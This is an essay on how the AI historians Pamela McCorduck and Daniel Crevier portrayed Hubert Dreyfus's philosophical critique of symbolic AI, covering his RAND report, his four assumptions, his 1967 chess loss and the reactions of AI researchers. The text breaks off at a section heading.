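# How historians of AI portrayed Hubert Dreyfus: McCorduck, Crevier and Boden

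## What Dreyfus argued and how AI researchers first replied

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and later at the University of California, Berkeley. From 1965 he argued that research in artificial intelligence (AI) rested on false assumptions about the mind. He drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, and especially on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Many AI researchers answered him angrily. Three historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck, Daniel Crevier and Margaret Boden, later wrote about the quarrel. A common view is that over the course of their books Dreyfus changes from a caricature into a critic whom events partly vindicated. He made more than one claim, so testing that view requires knowing fairly exactly what he argued.

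### Symbolic AI and Simon's predictions

Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI, which tries to produce intelligence by applying explicit rules to symbols and dominated the field from the 1950s to the 1980s. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, Brey (2001) breaks the idea into steps. Intelligent activity, whether adding numbers or playing chess, involves taking in information, processing it and giving a response. To process information, a system must first represent it in symbols. These work like words, in that "dog" neither looks like a dog nor has any intrinsic tie to one. The system then applies formal rules to the symbols based on their form, not their meaning. Digital computers do this with strings of zeros and ones, so they seemed the natural machines for testing the theory. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later summarized this view as the belief that minds and digital computers are both physical symbol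 systems.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, added heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a program's search through possibilities too numerous to try one by one. In November 1957 Simon made some predictions. Within ten years, he said, a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. (There was a fourth, about music of real aesthetic value, which Dreyfus quoted in 1965 and dropped in 1972.)

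### The alchemy report

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared those forecasts with the programs that existed. The RAND Corporation, a California research institute that had hired Dreyfus as a consultant, published the report that December. Dreyfus found that in game playing, problem solving and translation, a striking early result had been followed by unexpected trouble. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic treatise on logic. Its successor, the General Problem Solver, solved puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river. But by the end of 1962 Newell was writing that most of the problems of organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved. Translation had gone worst, even though researchers had a mechanical dictionary in 1954. After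 ten more years and about $16 million of government money, they knew far more about the complexity of language but still had no good automatic translations.

Dreyfus denied that AI's early successes showed that progress would continue. He did not claim to have proved that it must stop, and he had not. Two editors of an AI anthology had defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. By that standard, he remarked, the first man to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. Success at an easy task is evidence about a hard one only if both lie on a single scale, and he thought that the easy and hard tasks in AI did not.

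Dreyfus based this on how people do the same tasks. Simon had quoted a chess player thinking aloud as evidence for search guided by heuristics. The player first notices that a rook is undefended, and only then works through moves and replies. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers well under a hundred positions when analysing a move, so he could hardly have found the rook by checking the board piece by piece. If he had been searching well unconsciously, it would be odd for him to switch then to a slow, conscious search. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board had drawn the player's eye to the rook without his attending to any one of them. He called this fringe consciousness, adapting a phrase from the psychologist William James.

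Dreyfus argued that problem solving also requires telling the essential from the inessential, and he pointed out that programmers were doing this by hand. In a planning program for logic problems, Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program proper began. Language, he argued, requires what he called ambiguity tolerance. "Stand near me" may mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd and "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and neither listener needs to be given a distance in feet.

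Programs search where people rely on this sense of context. Searching works for logic or checkers, where the rules determine what can matter, but betting on horses has no such rules. A program can weigh each horse's age, jockey and past performance, but the result may depend on an allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's quarrel with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a program that examines every such possibility never finishes, while one that excludes them in advance will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. He ended with the comparison to alchemy that gave the report its title. Alchemists had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and that success kept them trying for centuries to make gold by methods that could not produce it.

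### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed AI researchers' confidence on a single premise, that thinking breaks down into simple, determinate operations. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) replaced this premise with four assumptions. He said researchers treated each of them as an axiom, when it was only one hypothesis among others.

The biological assumption is that the brain, usually at the level of its neurons, works in discrete steps through something like on/off switches. Dreyfus thought this was a question of fact that neurophysiology had more or less settled. A nerve cell fires in an all-or-nothing way, but the brain is digital only if each pulse stands for a step in the processing. If the rate of firing carries the information, as the mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in 1956, the brain is an analogue device, which works with continuously varying quantities.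 Even a digital brain would have given Simon little support, since randomly connected neurons need not be running a program of heuristic rules.

According to the psychological assumption, the mind operates on bits of information by following formal rules. The evidence came from comparing a program's steps with what people said as they solved the same problem aloud. Dreyfus objected that Newell and Simon's program matched only one person, had been adjusted to do so, and still left five exceptions. They could dismiss the exceptions only by assuming that the mind works like a program, which was the point at issue. He added that our ability to calculate a process in steps is no evidence that it happens in steps, since planets stay in orbit without solving the differential equations that astronomers use to describe their orbits.

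The epistemological assumption is the weaker claim that formal rules can express all knowledge and reproduce intelligent behaviour, whatever goes on in people's heads. Brey points out that it would be enough to save symbolic AI if the psychological assumption failed. A physicist can state what a cyclist achieves as a rule (ride in curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed) without supposing that the cyclist follows it. Dreyfus accepted such rules for physical motion and agreed that linguists had found rules for much of grammar, but he denied that rules could cover the use of language in actual situations. His main argument is a regress taken from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A complete theory needs further rules for recognising the situations in which a rule holds, and then rules for applying those. People stop the regress wherever the situation makes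 the meaning plain. Dreyfus said that a computer is not in a situation and so can stop only at data that need no interpretation.

Dreyfus rejected the ontological assumption, that everything relevant to intelligence consists of facts independent of one another and of any situation. Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, had guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand elements of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary life, and perhaps a million for great intelligence. Dreyfus replied that even a chair cannot be broken down into such elements. He argued that recognising a chair requires understanding how it relates to the shape of our bodies, to the institution of furniture and to the fact that people get tired, and that none of these can be understood in isolation either. Physics had succeeded by treating its objects as separable, but he saw no reason to expect the same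 approach to work for the human world.

Dreyfus replaced Minsky's store of facts with a common-sense background, the mostly unstated know-how and sense of context that lets people see what matters. His most fully worked example came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had studied machine translation. A boy called John looks for his toy box and finally finds it in the pen. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and every competent reader picks the playpen. Bar-Hillel attributed this to what readers know about the sizes of pens and boxes. Minsky therefore proposed giving the program enough everyday physics to conclude that the box is unlikely to be in a fountain pen.

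Dreyfus thought that this missed the difficulty. If someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the audience may well think the box is in a fountain pen. They still know how big pens usually are, but the situation changes how that fact bears on the meaning. Minsky's physics gives the right answer at home only because the programmer has assumed, without saying so, a normal setting. A programmer who adds a rule for spy films needs another rule to recognize when the speaker is in one, and the regress of rules begins again.

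### A narrow claim and a broad one

Dreyfus made two claims in these arguments, and later writers often confuse them. The narrow claim is that the symbolic programs of the 1960s would stall. In the alchemy report he wrote that the slowdown and the failed predictions "suggest the boundary may be near"; twenty pages later he wrote, less cautiously, that "the boundary is near". This was an empirical forecast, and he allowed that only experiment could show how far faster machines and cleverer heuristics would get. His remark that no program could play "even amateur chess" was also about the programs of 1965.

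Dreyfus's broad claim was that no digital computer could ever be intelligent in the way people are. He introduced it as a boundary that exists "near or far off". He contended that machines able to cope with the informal activities of daily life, such as using a natural language, "could not be digital computers". In 1972 he put it a little more carefully, writing that, so far as biology bears on the question, "the evidence is against the possibility of using digital computers to produce intelligence".

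Dreyfus did not claim that no machine could think. He looked forward to non-digital thinking machines, and he saw no objection in principle to an artificial agent that had a body and was made of parts sufficiently like ours. He also conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but argued that in practice nobody knew the equations and solving them would take prohibitively long.

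Connectionism, research on artificial neural networks that learn from examples instead of following rules written by hand, is a difficult case for judging Dreyfus. He noted in 1972 that a digital computer can simulate a network of neurons, and that the program doing so is not a heuristic program in Simon's sense. He also allowed that a neural network might recognise patterns. If such a simulation achieved intelligence, it would count against his statement about digital computers but not against his narrow claim, so anyone judging whether Dreyfus was right has to specify which claim they mean.

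### The first replies

RAND held a meeting of computer scientists the year after the report appeared, and Dreyfus later quoted the transcript, in which they used the words "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". Dreyfus had himself accused the field of producing "intellectual smog", and he admitted that the first part of his 1972 book had an accusatory tone. But Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, wrote the book's preface and urged researchers to welcome Dreyfus and correct him where he went wrong.

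Seymour Papert, a mathematician and colleague of Minsky's, wrote a long technical reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), an MIT memo marked as a draft. He said that he did not care about Dreyfus's conclusions, only about the quality of the arguments, which he thought dreadful. He was answering the alchemy report and a later article, four years before Dreyfus published the book with the four assumptions.

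One of his complaints was that introspection cannot show how a machine must work to get the same result as a person, and that it reveals little even about the brain. When we look at a clear blue sky, for example, we see no trace of the separate receptors in the retina. This is true, but it only partly answers Dreyfus, who had based his rook example on the player's recorded words. Until the last part of the report, Dreyfus had also granted that computers might handle the same information in their own way.

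Papert's more damaging charge was that Dreyfus treated the failure of one algorithm as proof that none could work. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by going through it entry by entry, and he drew conclusions about every conceivable digital computer from the slowness of that method. The racing argument looks open to the same charge, since it leaves out programs that decide as they run what is worth checking. Dreyfus's answer was that such a program would need access to every class of fact that might matter, and that no one could list them all, but he asserted this more than he proved it.

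Papert also objected that Dreyfus had not considered the size of the machine. Even if the failures showed that the tasks were beyond the computers of the day, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still manage them. This seems the most serious of Papert's objections to the broad claim, because a limit met on a small machine does not establish a limit on digital computers in general. Papert was also impatient with talk of the "infinite" number of facts that people know. He thought such statements, when made precise, were either false or as trivial as the observation that a computer cannot draw a round square.

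Papert also noticed that Dreyfus was making three separate claims: that a limit exists somewhere, that the field had stagnated, and that the limit lay just ahead. Knowing that a limit exists does not help a researcher who does not know where it is. Dreyfus had never said how to measure progress, and his case for stagnation relied largely on early papers reprinted in anthologies. Papert wrote that the pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of supersonic airliners worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane by themselves. An amateur would mistake this maturity for stagnation. The analogy explains how a field might advance without producing a spectacular machine, but it does not show that AI was doing so.

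Papert was angriest about the treatment of Simon, whom Dreyfus had accused of making misleading claims and keeping quiet about setbacks. Papert called the charges unfounded and said Dreyfus had collected difficulties that Simon and Newell themselves reported as technical problems and had declared them obstacles for all possible programs. Much of the evidence in the alchemy report comes from Simon and Newell's own papers, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that setbacks were concealed.

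### Three historians and four questions

McCorduck, a writer who interviewed many of the field's founders, published *Machines Who Think* in 1979. Crevier, an AI researcher, published *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* in 1993, after symbolic AI had lost much of its standing. Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, discussed Dreyfus in *Mind as Machine* (2006), her two-volume history of cognitive science.

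The same four questions apply to each book. Did the historian report Dreyfus's claims accurately and distinguish the narrow claim from the broad one? Did the historian judge those claims correctly? Did the historian credit Dreyfus with changing AI? Did the historian blame his manner for the reception he got?

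## McCorduck's portrait, from 1979 to 2019

Pamela McCorduck published *Machines Who Think* fourteen years after the alchemy report, when most of the people in the quarrel were still working and willing to talk about it. She gave Dreyfus his own chapter of nearly thirty pages, titled "L'Affaire Dreyfus". The title puns on the case of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army officer. *Reading About the Dreyfus Affair* (Petzold, 2024) describes that case as a wrongful conviction for espionage amid open antisemitism. McCorduck seems to have chosen the pun because people also remember the French affair for the way everyone took sides. She evidently did not mean that Hubert Dreyfus was the innocent victim of an institution.

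### A chapter on resistance

The chapter is in the part of the book titled "Resistance". It follows a chapter on AI's critics in general, in which McCorduck speculates about why AI provokes people to extremes and discusses Mortimer Taube, an earlier opponent whom she classes as the first extremist. Readers therefore come to Dreyfus's arguments already thinking of him as an example of a reaction that needs a psychological explanation.

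In the chapter summaries in her table of contents, McCorduck introduces Dreyfus as AI's "bitterest critic", who examined the evidence and found it wanting. She says that a computer "walloped him at chess" and that his demands continue to be met, but adds in parentheses, "Or do they?" She presents him as an example of "the committed mind", which finds only what it expects to find, and says in the same sentence that scientists with the opposite commitment also find what they expect.

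That is more even-handed than her reputation as a partisan would suggest, but only up to a point. In her account, the scientists' commitments lead to the work described in "The Turning Point" and "Realizations", while Dreyfus's leads to an episode of resistance. Explaining beliefs by temperament also doesn't settle whether they are true. Both sides may have seen what they wanted to see in the chess programs of 1965, but that didn't affect how well the programs played.

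McCorduck described Dreyfus's position fairly. She set out the four assumptions and presented his complaint as one about a public misunderstanding, which he blamed on researchers who claimed that thinking machines were here or just around the corner. She also reported that he expected AI to run into limits and that he hinted this would happen soon.

### The RAND commission

McCorduck reconstructed the affair largely from interviews with the participants. It began when Dreyfus published a half-page objection to a talk that Simon gave in the spring of 1961. Paul Armer of RAND had not seen the objection when he hired Dreyfus for a summer. Armer thought he was getting an impartial critic, but Dreyfus wrote a paper that attacked the foundations of the field. Armer held the paper back for a time, but eventually decided that he had no right to suppress it just because "it came to a conclusion you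 didn't like". After RAND released it, it became one of the institute's best sellers.

Dreyfus noted on the first page of the report that it grew out of an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, though some retellings put that summer in 1965. The printed version is dated December 1965, sixteen months after the talk. Armer may not have been responsible for the whole delay, since Dreyfus presumably spent some of that time writing.

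Simon was furious. He accused Dreyfus of playing politics and said he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage". The name mattered to him because he, Newell and Shaw had developed the Logic Theorist at RAND. In a note on the first page, RAND did distance itself from the paper, stating that the views were the author's own and that it reproduced such papers as a courtesy to its staff. Few readers pay attention to such notes, so Simon was probably right that the name lent the paper weight. Still, the decision to publish it was Armer's.

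McCorduck also recorded the view of Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford researcher and one of the two anthology editors whose definition of progress Dreyfus had compared to climbing a tree to reach the moon. Feigenbaum said that what Dreyfus had to offer was phenomenology: "That ball of fluff. That cotton candy!" Another researcher told her that Dreyfus was too silly to take seriously. Neither remark is an argument, but Feigenbaum's reflects the real obstacle that Dreyfus took his account of human skill from philosophers whom AI researchers had mostly not read, and who offered descriptions of experience where the researchers wanted experiments or programs.

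### The chess match

The best-known part of the affair depends on the exact wording of one sentence. In the alchemy report, Dreyfus reviewed the record of chess programs. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had written one that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. A year later a program by Alex Bernstein did about as well on a full board. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. The three men themselves rated all these programs as mediocre. Dreyfus concluded that "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that the world championship was only two years away. His claim about amateur chess was slightly harsh even for 1965, since a few pages earlier he had quoted a report that Bernstein's program played two "passable amateur games". But he was plainly describing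 existing programs.

The New Yorker covered the story in a short, amused item on 11 June 1966. It retold the defeat by the ten-year-old and used Dreyfus's idea of fringe consciousness to explain why machines cannot home in on the interesting part of the board. The website Afflictor reprinted it and took its headline from a sentence in which the magazine remarked that none of the computers built in the meantime had "failed to play a stupid game". That is a fair paraphrase of Dreyfus, and it too is about programs that people had already written.

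At MIT, meanwhile, Richard Greenblatt was working on a much better program, Mac Hack. According to *A bit more re John McCarthy*, a 2026 post to an internet-history mailing list, in January 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play people under regular tournament conditions, and that spring it beat a player rated 1510, about the strength of a middling club player. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it that year, and Dreyfus lost, to Papert's great satisfaction. Papert's memo has the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by another, "Nor Can Dreyfus".

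A bulletin of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of computer scientists, reported the result. Its headline attributed to Dreyfus the view that a ten-year-old can beat the machine, followed by "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus protested in print that he had never said a computer would not play chess. Simon answered that people bitten by Dreyfus's "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back. He suggested that Dreyfus be the first to cool off, "a recovery of your sense of humor being a good first step". McCorduck included both the protest and the reply in her chapter. In the passage she quotes, Simon responds to Dreyfus's tone and does not dispute his correction.

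Dreyfus was right about his own words, because his sentence was about the programs of 1965 and a program written in 1967 could not falsify it. He was also too weak a player to be much of a test. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack VI" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur in his 1972 book, where he acknowledged the defeat (with rather poor grace, in the opinion of the reviewer for The New York Review of Books). The match did not support Simon's forecast either, which fell due that November, when no computer was anywhere near the world championship.

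But the protest covers only one sentence, and Dreyfus had also used chess as evidence of stagnation. He wrote that the only improvement in nine years seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a larger board. Within two years of the report, a program had beaten him and at least one tournament player. That counts against stagnation in chess, and it is some evidence against his suggestion that the boundary was near.

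Dreyfus had also argued that people find good chess moves through fringe consciousness, and that significant progress on tasks requiring it must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". One win over a rank amateur could not show whether he was right about this. For chess, the question was settled in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer that searched enormous numbers of positions, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Dreyfus may still have been right about how people play, but he was wrong to infer from it how well a machine could play by other means.

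The incident was later retold in a form that made Dreyfus look much more foolish. The ten-year-old won a single game in 1960, but a writer for CASTAC, an anthropology of technology group, says Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat a human, "even a child". The same writer mentions Greenblatt's dry comment that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player. In the 2026 mailing-list post he again appears as the sceptic who had publicly asserted what no computer could ever do. McCorduck is not to blame for this version, since she printed his denial, but her summary omits the denial and mentions the walloping, which is easier to remember.

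### Her verdicts

McCorduck mainly criticized Dreyfus's manner. She wrote that his derision had "estranged anyone he might have enlightened", and she thought that a pity. She was conceding that Dreyfus had something to teach, but also claiming that researchers would have listened to him if he had been more polite. Her own evidence only partly supports this claim. Simon did respond to Dreyfus's tone and not his substance, and Papert had been angriest about the charges against Simon. But Feigenbaum's contempt was for phenomenology itself, and a more polite Dreyfus would not have changed his opinion of it.

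McCorduck also asked why AI researchers had made so little effort to contradict Dreyfus if he was so wrong-headed. Apart from Papert's memo and a few critical reviews of the 1972 book, they had mostly not replied. They may have had no answer, or they may have thought that building programs was the answer. McCorduck leaned toward the second view, but she deserves credit for raising the question in a book whose heroes were these same researchers.

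McCorduck was blunter about his influence. The field had made progress on some of the difficulties Dreyfus described, but her impression was that this had happened piecemeal, as researchers dealt with hard problems, and "owes nothing to Dreyfus". This is plausible, since anyone trying to make a program understand a children's story will discover the need for common-sense background without reading Heidegger. But it is hard to establish independent discovery through interviews, especially when the critic has insulted the people being interviewed and their colleagues laugh at him. Some researchers did later acknowledge a debt to him.

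### Where she stood

McCorduck had known the field since 1960 and was close to several of the men Dreyfus attacked. Her husband, Joseph Traub, headed the computer science department at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, until the couple left for New York in 1979. She dedicated her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), to Traub's memory and to Feigenbaum, "dearest of friends for even longer".

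In the memoir she describes a phone call on 9 November 1979 from Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had become a critic of AI on moral grounds. Calling from West Berlin, he spent forty minutes going through the errors he had found in her book. He also complained that she posed as neutral but was a partisan. He said he could tell whose side she was on because the three people she had thanked for reading the final manuscript were Newell, Simon and Minsky. McCorduck replied that she had begun as neutral but had become excited by the boldness of the project, and that the three had read only for technical content. She recalls that each complained about different things and that she had to resist writing the book each of them wanted.

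Weizenbaum had his own grievance, because McCorduck had suggested in print that he took up moral criticism as his scientific work dried up. By her account, the call finally came down to his demand to know who had told her he would have given his right arm to produce a certain piece of AI research, and she refused to say. But he was right about the readers. Dreyfus had attacked the work of all three, and a comparable reader from Dreyfus's side might have caught different problems. This would matter even if the three men changed nothing in the text, since a historian who spends years among people she admires tends to absorb their sense of which objections are serious.

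Newell wrote McCorduck a three-page letter when the book came out, saying he liked it very much and calling it "not merely history but an entry into the intellectual lists", that is, a contribution to the fight. He also told her off for ignoring linguistics and psychology. Simon called the book the most reliable source on AI's first couple of decades, according to the website of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The site dates his praise to March 2004, which must be wrong because he died in 2001. His endorsement is good evidence that the founders recognised themselves in the book, but it doesn't show that the portrait of Dreyfus is accurate, because Simon was the man Dreyfus had attacked most.

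She also had a more personal reason for disliking arguments about what machines could never do. In *The Male Gaze*, a chapter of the memoir, she writes of her "romance with AI" and recalls thinking that if intelligence could exist outside the male human skull, then everything people had told her about the limits of women was stupidity. She made the connection in public on 26 May 1976, at a panel in Berkeley organised by Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic. In her opening remarks she compared philosophers who denied that machines could think with the nineteenth-century doctors and philosophers who had denied that women could. The audience laughed, as she had intended. Dreyfus, who was also on the panel, was furious and protested that he had never said women couldn't think.

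McCorduck reports that she lost count of how often he began a sentence that evening with "That's not what I said". She put this down to a rhetorician's tricks, but it is just as likely that he was tired of being misquoted, as he had been about chess. Her comparison was funny but not a good argument. The doctors were wrong about women because the evidence of women's thinking was all around them, but in 1976 there was no comparable evidence for machines.

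They had a cordial dinner afterwards, and on 21 July she interviewed him for the book. She found him likable and dreadfully nervous. When she asked why he was so angry with AI researchers, he seemed surprised, then suggested that he might be attacking them for the excessive rationality he most disliked in himself. She also pressed him on his arguments and was astonished that he could not answer some of her objections. McCorduck had read and questioned Dreyfus, which many of his opponents had not done. She had made herself read through *What Computers Can't Do*, taking notes, and was not sure that she had understood it all, or that it was all clear to Dreyfus himself.

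### The permissions quarrel and the memoir

*Machines Who Think* stayed in print for nearly twenty years, and a new publisher reissued it for its twenty-fifth anniversary (McCorduck, 2004). McCorduck added a long section on the intervening decades and wrote to Dreyfus for permission to reprint her quotations from his book. By her account, which is the only one, he insisted that she telephone him, then refused permission and said he was seriously considering suing her for defaming his character. She laughed, pointed out that the book was twenty-five years old, told him she would wait to hear from his lawyer and hung up. The new edition went to press without the quotations.

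Dreyfus's refusal is understandable, since he believed that others had used his words to make him look absurd. But it also worked against him, because the 2004 edition gives readers Simon's and Feigenbaum's insults in full and less of his own prose to weigh against them.

While McCorduck was promoting the reissue on a San Francisco radio programme, Dreyfus was the first caller. He gleefully told listeners that a recent race for self-driving cars, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had been a rout, with the best car managing 7.4 miles of a 142-mile course. In her version, he took this as proof "that machines could never…etc.", which omits the rest of his claim. She answered that science is often incremental and that the next year's car might go ten miles. In 2005 several cars finished the course. If Dreyfus said "never", he had repeated the mistake that Papert identified in 1968,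 of treating one failure as proof that no machine could succeed.

She tells this story in a chapter of the memoir called "Dissenters", where she is much harder on him than she was in 1979. She calls his contributions to the debate "finally inconsequential" and describes his book as one of a series of screeds written to make humans feel superior. She says phrases such as "being-in-a-situation" made her reach for her peashooter, and she treats his later boast of having won as a joke. By contrast, she thought John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment against machine understanding, was a substantial challenge, and she regrets that it appeared only after her history. She was kinder to Dreyfus in a journal entry from 1999, where she found the physicist Roger Penrose a slightly more interesting adversary than Dreyfus but a less convincing one.

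By 2019 McCorduck had some reason for confidence. Programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and neural networks were recognising faces. These successes were evidence against Dreyfus's broad claim about digital computers, but not against his narrow one about the symbolic programs of the 1960s. In a footnote, McCorduck quotes a joke by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, that a more accurate title for Dreyfus's book would be *What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do*. On their reading, he was right about one kind of program, and the machines that later succeeded were of another kind. McCorduck nevertheless calls Dreyfus inconsequential.

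### How far "caricature" fits

"Caricature" is too strong a word for the 1979 chapter. McCorduck stated Dreyfus's position accurately, recorded his protest about the chess headline and asked why his opponents had not answered him. But she exaggerated how much his temperament explained. In her memoir, she says that she treated him respectfully in the history but also told the truth, "which often made him look foolish".

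The word fits the memoir better, where Dreyfus brandishes a hatchet and bounces on his chair like a demented puppeteer's marionette. Some of the change comes from the form, since a memoirist is free to settle scores, and McCorduck was writing after a threatened lawsuit and after Dreyfus's death in 2017. Her portrait grew less generous over forty years, at least in its language, whereas people often see the histories as a whole moving from caricature to vindication.

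McCorduck's portrait also became less accurate on one point, as her own journal shows. She wrote in 2019 that Dreyfus "could never, ever utter the words, 'I was wrong.'" But a few pages earlier in the same chapter, she prints her journal entry on the July 1976 interview, in which he replies to her objections with "Yes, that's weak" and "No, I don't have an answer for that."

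## Crevier's partial concession in 1993

Daniel Crevier, a Canadian engineer born in 1947, received his doctorate from MIT in 1974. Five years later he founded Coreco, a company in machine vision, the branch of engineering that gets computers to interpret pictures. He was also teaching engineering at the University of Quebec by the time he published *AI* (Crevier, 1993), which tells the field's history partly through the recollections of people who had been there.

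Garvey (2018), a scholar of science and technology, cites Crevier, who worked in AI, and McCorduck, who had friends in the field, as examples of insiders writing AI history. Crevier was also an optimist, and the reviewer for Publishers Weekly compared his book to a sermon preached to believers. He had little reason to favour Dreyfus, which makes his concessions somewhat more credible.

### What had changed since 1979

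In 1967 Minsky predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1982 he told a reporter that the problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) quotes both remarks in a new introduction to his 1972 book. He says the trouble began with attempts to write programs that could understand children's stories, which failed because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old.

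Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. These could be useful within their speciality but failed on cases just outside it. Japan's government backed a ten-year project to build intelligent machines and closed it in 1992, conceding that it had barely affected the world computer market. A group at Rockefeller University and Cornell's medical college gave up on a program for diagnosing blood diseases, concluding that experienced physicians recognise patterns but cannot explain how, and so cannot transfer the skill to a computer. Dreyfus picked these examples to suit his case, but the group's explanation is very close to what he had said about chess players in 1965.

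Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation that reviewed past AI forecasts, concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was more about commercially useful expert systems than about human-level intelligence. Much of the field had therefore stopped promising human-level intelligence, which Dreyfus said it could not deliver, even before expert systems disappointed people.

Douglas Lenat was an exception. With his project, Cyc, he set out to write down the millions of things that everyone knows and encyclopedias leave out, for example that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat saw that people need such knowledge to understand even simple sentences. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", readers take "it" to be the dog, but if the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", they take "it" to be the window. Lenat gave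 Cyc a 60 percent chance of success.

Dreyfus objected that storing facts was easier than finding the relevant ones. The more a person knows about a situation, the more easily the relevant facts come to mind, whereas a program that searches a database slows down as the database grows. Lenat admitted this and proposed adding further knowledge to guide the search. Dreyfus replied that this would only give the program more facts to search, repeating his earlier argument about the regress of rules.

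Meanwhile, approaches without explicit symbols had revived. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work on neural networks, already had 6,000 orders when it went on sale in 1986. At MIT, Rodney Brooks was building robots that responded directly to their surroundings instead of using a symbolic model of them. By 1996, according to a history article in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Andy Clark described symbolic AI in a textbook as one of three main approaches, alongside connectionism and artificial life, in which he included embodied intelligence.

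### The lunch boycott

Crevier gave Dreyfus about thirteen pages (120–132). The most repeated detail from them is Dreyfus's recollection that MIT colleagues working in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Crevier also included an account from Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, a program that made many users feel they were speaking with an empathic psychologist, according to his MIT News obituary, *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*. Weizenbaum openly disagreed with Dreyfus about AI, but he found his colleagues' behaviour unprofessional and childish, and he made a point of eating with Dreyfus where they could see him. He said he wanted to show them that "theirs was not the way to treat a human being".

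Both men were recalling events from long before, and Weizenbaum's version reflects well on him. By 1993 he also had his own quarrel with the field. But he had no wish to make Dreyfus's arguments look good, so his account is fairly strong evidence that the boycott happened.

The story now circulates on social media. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, complain that people present Dreyfus as a prophet whom the establishment punished for being right. Crevier's evidence doesn't support that moral. Weizenbaum thought Dreyfus was wrong and also thought his own colleagues were treating Dreyfus badly, and these views are consistent.

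The episode complicates McCorduck's view that Dreyfus's derision kept researchers from learning from him. Crevier shows that both sides were rude, and elsewhere in the book he quotes Minsky saying of Dreyfus and other philosophical critics that "they misunderstand, and should be ignored". Minsky dismissed these critics, including the polite ones, because he thought they did not understand the subject.

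### The verdict on page 125

Crevier's best-known judgement is that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments". This vindicates Dreyfus only in part, though it goes further than McCorduck had. Crevier endorsed "some" of the "comments", a word that fits Dreyfus's observations about programs better than his philosophy. The evidence of the 1980s supported the narrow claim that symbolic programs would stall, but it could not show that no digital computer would ever be intelligent, and Crevier's wording does not commit him to this broader claim.

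Crevier added that if Dreyfus had made his criticisms less aggressively, the "constructive actions they suggested might have been taken much earlier". McCorduck had also regretted Dreyfus's manner, but Crevier went further by suggesting that it had delayed the field.

This claim is harder to accept, because Dreyfus's comments suggested few constructive actions. In the alchemy report, he asked what could now be done toward building intelligent machines. His answer began "Nothing directly", and for the long run he recommended non-digital automata. A sympathetic reader might have taken this as a reason to study systems more like the brain, most obviously neural networks.

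But researchers had other reasons for dropping neural networks in the late 1960s. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe how Minsky and Papert, whose laboratory was competing with the network projects for money, began circulating drafts of a book against neural networks in about 1965. Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer networks could not compute certain functions without absurdly large resources. They also gave the impression that adding layers would not help, which they had not proved. Networks also needed a lot of calculation to tell a horizontal line from a vertical one, while symbolic programs on the same computers were proving theorems.

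The Dreyfus brothers blame much of this on a philosophical prejudice against holism, the view that one cannot understand a whole by analysing its parts separately. They are not neutral on that point. But the shortage of computing power was real, and more courtesy from Dreyfus would not have fixed it. Crevier also excuses the researchers too readily. If Dreyfus's comments were accurate, they could have acted on them however rude he was.

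### The four assumptions, one by one

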